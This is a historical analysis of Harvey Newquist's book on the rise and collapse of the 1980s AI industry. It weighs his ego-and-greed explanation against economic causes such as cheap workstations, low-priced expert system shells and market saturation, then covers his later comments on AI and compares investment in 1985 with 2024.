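Moravec was also defending his own institutions. He thought the book slighted McCarthy's laboratory, where he had done his doctoral research, and Carnegie Mellon, where he worked. He accused Newquist of sneering at academics and fawning over executives from the best business schools. The first charge is easy to believe, since even the jacket text jokes about "post-pubescent geniuses" who would rather sleep beside a computer than another person. The second fits less well, because according to Barger the book treats the industry's salespeople and the managers who replaced Noftsker harshly. Despite his complaints, Moravec found the book "pretty interesting" within its "one-sided scope".

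## What the book argues about ego, money and hype

If "man is the real story" of AI, the character of the people who ran the companies should explain much of how those companies fared. The jacket text describes intelligent computers as weapons "in the wars of corporate competition and personal egos". The subtitle names genius, ego and greed, and the stories other writers retell from the book suggest what Newquist means by each.

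In the book, genius means technical brilliance, usually in a young programmer with little interest in business. Howard Cannon of Symbolics is an example. In late 1982 the company was short of money, and its investors would not provide more until it had a working 3600. As Phillips retells the story, Noftsker sent Cannon to California to get three of the machines running, and Cannon received a Porsche for it.

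Newquist's example of ego among the professors seems to be Roger Schank, who insisted on a BMW when he started Cognitive Systems. According to Barger's synopsis, Schank had to resign from both Yale and his company in 1988, but a year later he was at Northwestern University with funding from Andersen Consulting.

Greed is the wish for quick money, among investors as well as founders. IntelliGenetics is a mild example. Four Stanford scientists founded the company in 1980 to sell software for genetic engineering. It raised $9 million on the stock market in December 1983, moved into expert system shells and renamed itself IntelliCorp. By November 1985 it had never reported any earnings, but investors soon bought another $22.7 million of its shares.

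### The argument, step by step

The book is a narrative, so any formal version of its argument is a reconstruction. This one is based on the jacket text, the e-book's blurb and the events in Barger's synopsis:

1. By 1980 AI research had produced real results, but the techniques were immature.
2. Founders and investors promised more than the techniques could do.
3. Money went to the companies that made the promises.
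4. Vanity and poor management kept those companies from changing course when their products disappointed.
5. The industry therefore collapsed.

The science was real but immature. American Express earned a return of 45 to 67 per cent from the productivity savings of its credit-approval program alone. But according to Phillips, companies put very few of the expert systems built in the 1980s into regular use.

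### What the industry promised

Market forecasts show how inflated expectations were. In 1986, predictions for the AI market of 1990 ranged from $2 billion, in the magazine *Financial World*, to $12 billion, from the consulting firm Arthur D. Little. Phillips estimates that the actual figure was about $400 million, which would make the forecasts between 5 and 30 times too high. Arthur D. Little had its own AI centre and stood to gain from a boom. The founders did not make these forecasts, but Phillips says their companies' executives did nothing to slow the hype because it brought them customers and funding. A writer who worked with AI vendors at the time recalls in Software Memories' *AI memories* that the expert systems business never grew very large but received undue attention.

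According to the blurb that Newquist's company gave the 2021 e-book, the industry crashed when "the promises of thinking machines" proved too much for researchers. Muehlhauser, who used Newquist's book among other histories, concluded instead that the hype of the early 1980s was mainly about narrow, commercially useful expert systems, and that few people were promising a machine with human-level intelligence.

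Part of Muehlhauser's evidence is a collection of 65 published forecasts of human-level AI, only three of which date from 1971 to 1992. Two of those were by Moravec, and all three relied on trends in computing power. Muehlhauser also went back to two articles in *Fortune*. The first, from 1982, opens with the question of whether AI was on the threshold of a breakthrough, but it is mostly about how hard it was to make even simple programs work. In the second, from 1984, Minsky and Schank say that expert systems relied largely on 20-year-old programming techniques.

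Muehlhauser calls the evidence mixed, and published forecasts don't reliably show what salesmen told customers. Schank described a property developer in 1984 who believed that an expert system contained everything a person knew, and the developer must have picked up that belief somewhere. Still, Muehlhauser is probably right about most of the industry. The companies mainly promised that a program would do one specialist's task at a profit. Such a promise can fail even if the program works, because a competitor may sell a cheaper one.

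### What investors paid for

Investors rewarded the promises, but not consistently. When Teknowledge went public in March 1986, its shares cost $13 each, or 81 times its annualised operating earnings. But the venture capitalist Frederick Adler had called AI "faddish" at an MIT conference in 1983. The *San Francisco Chronicle* reported in February 1985 that AI was out of favour with venture investors, then six months later listed it among the areas most likely to grow fast.

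Investors also pushed companies towards the wrong business. As Phillips explains, venture capitalists wanted software firms to sell products. A finished program costs almost nothing to copy, so sales can grow without more staff, whereas a consulting firm has to hire people for each new contract. But most customers could not set up an expert system without consultants, so the companies had to do the consulting their investors disliked. At Inference, the consulting unit earned all the profit from 1988 to 1990. However modest its founders were, any company that took venture capital would have felt this pressure, which could be called "greed".

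### Palladian, Teknowledge and Apex

Palladian fits Newquist's argument best. Philip Cooper used his MIT master's thesis as a business plan and secured funding from Morgan Stanley, Harvard University and the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins, among others. The company raised more than $20 million, many times its best year's revenue. Its first program, the Financial Advisor, helped companies evaluate large investments. It went on sale in August 1985 for $95,000 and was full of bugs. Another program, for planning factory operations, cost $136,000.

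But Palladian changed its plans more often than one would expect if vanity were the explanation. After seeing the shell makers struggle, Cooper sold finished applications instead. In December 1986 the company renamed the Financial Advisor because the name suggested that only finance departments would need it. In March 1987 it moved the program from Symbolics machines to a cheaper Apollo workstation, and Cooper resigned five months later.

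Teknowledge is harder to fit into the argument. At the end of 1985 it announced that it was abandoning Lisp for C, a standard programming language that ran on ordinary computers. By that argument, vanity should have prevented this correction, which upset much of the AI community. Phillips is inconsistent about the timing, since she lists Teknowledge among the firms that switched too late but also calls it the first major expert systems company to switch.

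The change did not save the company. In the second half of 1985, services brought in half its sales and software only a quarter. Poor management had left its $12,000 shell, M.1, incompatible with its more powerful one, S.1, so a customer who outgrew M.1 had to start again. The company could do much less about Paperback Software's $99 shell, although it tried suing. In 1988 the company lost $10 million on revenue of $14 million.

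A third company, Applied Expert Systems, or Apex, avoided many of the faults that Newquist describes. It took no venture capital, and it delivered a working program, PlanPower, to its main customer, Travelers Insurance. PlanPower, which advised financial planners on their clients' investments and taxes, ran only on a Xerox Lisp machine. Other customers balked at buying special hardware when most planners did not use computers at all. Changes in the tax laws then ended many tax shelters, and Travelers left that business. Apex's revenue fell from $8–9 million to $2 million "in a day". This account comes from Fred Luconi, one of the founders, who had an obvious reason to blame the tax code. But his company chose the hardware itself, and that mistake looks more like poor judgment than vanity.

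### Cheap computers and cheap shells

The Lisp machine businesses of Texas Instruments and Xerox are the clearest evidence against an explanation based on founders' egos. Both were large, established companies that could afford losses. In 1985 Texas Instruments signed a three-year, $42 million contract to supply Lisp machines to the computer maker Sperry, when the whole market was worth only $85 million. Xerox agreed to sell Apex 1,000 machines for $20 million, probably the contract that Barger lists as later cancelled. By 1986 the market had grown to $200 million. Symbolics had 58 per cent, LMI 13, Texas Instruments 12 and Xerox 9.

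All four companies lost the business within about six years. LMI went bankrupt in 1987. Xerox moved its AI unit into a new company, Envos, and closed it in 1989. Texas Instruments dropped its Explorer in early 1991, and Symbolics filed for bankruptcy in 1993. The companies differed in size, financing and management, but all sold the same kind of computer.

Phillips uses Moore's law to explain the problem. The law observes that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every 18 months, which most people take to mean that speed doubles too. If a Lisp machine runs Lisp four times as fast as an ordinary workstation and its maker does nothing, the lead disappears after two doublings, or three years. The maker can redesign the machine, but must recover the cost from few sales. Symbolics built only 1,000 to 2,000 of its model 3600 computers. A redesign costing, say, $10 million would add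 $5,000 to the price of each machine if 2,000 were sold, but only $100 to the price of each workstation if 100,000 were sold.

Specialised hardware sometimes succeeds. Senator points out that some of the world's richest corporations make today's AI chips, while Lisp machines were made in small numbers and bought mainly by research laboratories.

Lisp machine makers were also running out of customers. By 1987, Phillips writes, everyone who wanted a Lisp machine had one, and the price of a Symbolics machine had dropped from $140,000 to $40,000 in six years. Barger also attributes the collapse to saturation. He lists Intel's 386 chip, which made personal computers fast enough to compete, only under 1988, so the chip probably made a recovery impossible but did not start the decline. Moravec similarly places cheap Unix workstations first and personal computers a few years later.

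Software prices fell even further. IntelliCorp's KEE cost $60,000, about 600 times as much as Paperback's shell. Many customers also built their own systems. According to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, the chemical company DuPont had 100 in use by 1988, and they saved an estimated $10 million a year. An average saving of $100,000 a year per system would hardly have justified buying KEE and a Lisp machine for every project.

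Building in-house was also expensive. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024), a column in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh reports that by 1989 the Digital Equipment Corporation needed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems. Few companies could afford that. Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which start-ups with close university ties also brought to market at about the same time. The database companies thrived, and the best known, Oracle, became one of the world's most successful businesses. Oracle's co-founder Larry Ellison was not known for modesty, so a large ego cannot have been enough to make a software company fail.

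Government spending also supported the market for a time. Haigh describes the whole boom as a "government-funded AI bubble". Companies with links to MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon won many of the early government contracts, and Phillips says they later struggled to support themselves with corporate customers. Inference had weaker academic ties and got less of this work, so it had to find private customers sooner, which helped it survive when DARPA cut its spending.

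Newquist knew about many of these causes. Phillips cites the book on how $99 shells affected Teknowledge, and Barger's synopsis includes the saturated market and the 386 chip, so the dispute is about how much weight to give these causes. The economic causes explain why every maker of Lisp machines lost the business, and management helps explain when and how a particular company failed. Thomas Knight, who helped design the machines at Symbolics, told Phillips that the company never had better than mediocre management but would probably have struggled even with good managers.

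### Naivety and inexperience

Moravec agreed that the people were at fault, but he thought "naivete and dilettantism deserve equal billing" with the traits in the subtitle. His addition is useful because a vain founder ignores what customers want, while a naive one does not know how to find out. Teknowledge sent salesmen straight from business school to show corporate buyers a program that chose wine to go with dinner. Ego had little to do with its failure to impress them. But naivety cannot explain the losses at Texas Instruments and Xerox, since both had long experience of selling to businesses.

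Phillips also puts inexperience first on her list of causes. She argues that professors were used to building prototypes for research sponsors and did not know how to turn them into products. Most of her other causes concern business decisions: companies confused products with consulting, misjudged what customers could use and let expectations get out of control. She also blames journalists, a group that included Newquist, and writes that in some respects "the press created and then destroyed the artificial intelligence industry".

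She best supports Newquist's emphasis on ego when she discusses Lisp. She finds "a large amount of hubris" in the AI community's belief that Lisp would change how computers everywhere worked. Corporate computer departments had few Lisp programmers and kept their data in systems written in other languages. Companies that expected these departments to adapt were overrating their own importance, even if no single founder was especially vain.

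Phillips used Newquist's book as data and thanked him for his help, so her agreement with him about events only weakly confirms his account. She was also connected to her subject through her supervisor, Patrick Winston, who had run MIT's AI laboratory and advised Gold Hill, one of the companies she studied. Still, she reached her own view of the causes and gave markets and business models more space than personalities.

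### What Newquist has said since

Newquist now runs the Relayer Group, which published the e-book and created a touring museum exhibition, *Artificial Intelligence: Your Mind & the Machine*. When the exhibition opened in September 2019, he told the Orlando Science Center that AI had "no ability to think, no awareness, no consciousness". For example, he said, a program that finds new stars in satellite photographs could not tell a guitar from a gorilla. That was true of such a program, but other image-recognition programs could already do so.

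Newquist was still cautious about AI in February 2021, the month the e-book came out at Barnes & Noble. Although the e-book's blurb dates AI's return to 2015, he said in Discovery Place's *Understanding AI and how it is used in our everyday lives* (2021) that AI "isn't anywhere near the point where it can take over your job". He did not expect it to become more aware of the world around it in the near future, and he said "no one knows" whether it could ever be as smart as humans.

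His remark about jobs was reasonable in 2021 but is a poor guide to AI now. The museum's article described AI as able to do only the task it was programmed for, and such a program could hardly replace a worker whose job includes many tasks. A general-purpose model can now write software, translate documents and answer questions on many subjects.

These abilities do not settle whether AI can think or is conscious. Newquist told Discovery Place that asking whether a machine can think is like asking whether a submarine can swim, a comparison the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made decades earlier.

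By early 2025 Newquist was more worried about the companies. In East Idaho News' *New Museum of Idaho exhibit highlights history and evolution of AI*, he called the new Chinese model from DeepSeek a "game-changer" and said that companies would not regulate themselves because "there's too much money at stake". He disliked government regulation but thought AI needed "some guardrails". This is close to the book's theme of greed, but the companies of the 1980s sold products that did too little for the sake of money, whereas Newquist now feared that companies would fail to restrain harmful products for the same reason.

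His other recent statements add less. An October 2025 press release, the Science Center of Iowa's *Artificial Intelligence Exhibit Opening at SCI in January 2026*, repeats his 2019 remarks almost word for word. innovationIOWA's *New Science Center exhibit invites visitors to explore how AI works in* (2026) quotes the exhibition's account of the 1980s, in which AI products "could only do very specific things" when people expected more. The quoted text doesn't mention ego or greed, but an exhibition for all ages has little room for business disputes.

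### AI investment in 1985 and 2024

Senator compares the roughly $1 billion invested in AI in 1985 with more than $252 billion of corporate investment in 2024, a figure from Stanford University's AI Index. That is about 250 times as much, or more than 80 times after adjusting for inflation.

The 1985 figure is a rough estimate, and the two figures may count different kinds of spending, but different definitions are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

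The comparison shows how much more money companies now invest in AI, but not whether the investments will pay off. Senator reports that 78 per cent of organisations use AI for at least one function. He also cites an MIT project's finding that 95 per cent of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. He was writing soon after OpenAI released GPT-5, so that finding concerns older models than those in use now.

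Senator thinks the expert systems boom ended in disillusionment because people had expected more than the technology could do. He thinks the current boom could deflate slowly as people learn what the models are good for, or could prove justified, as the internet boom eventually did.
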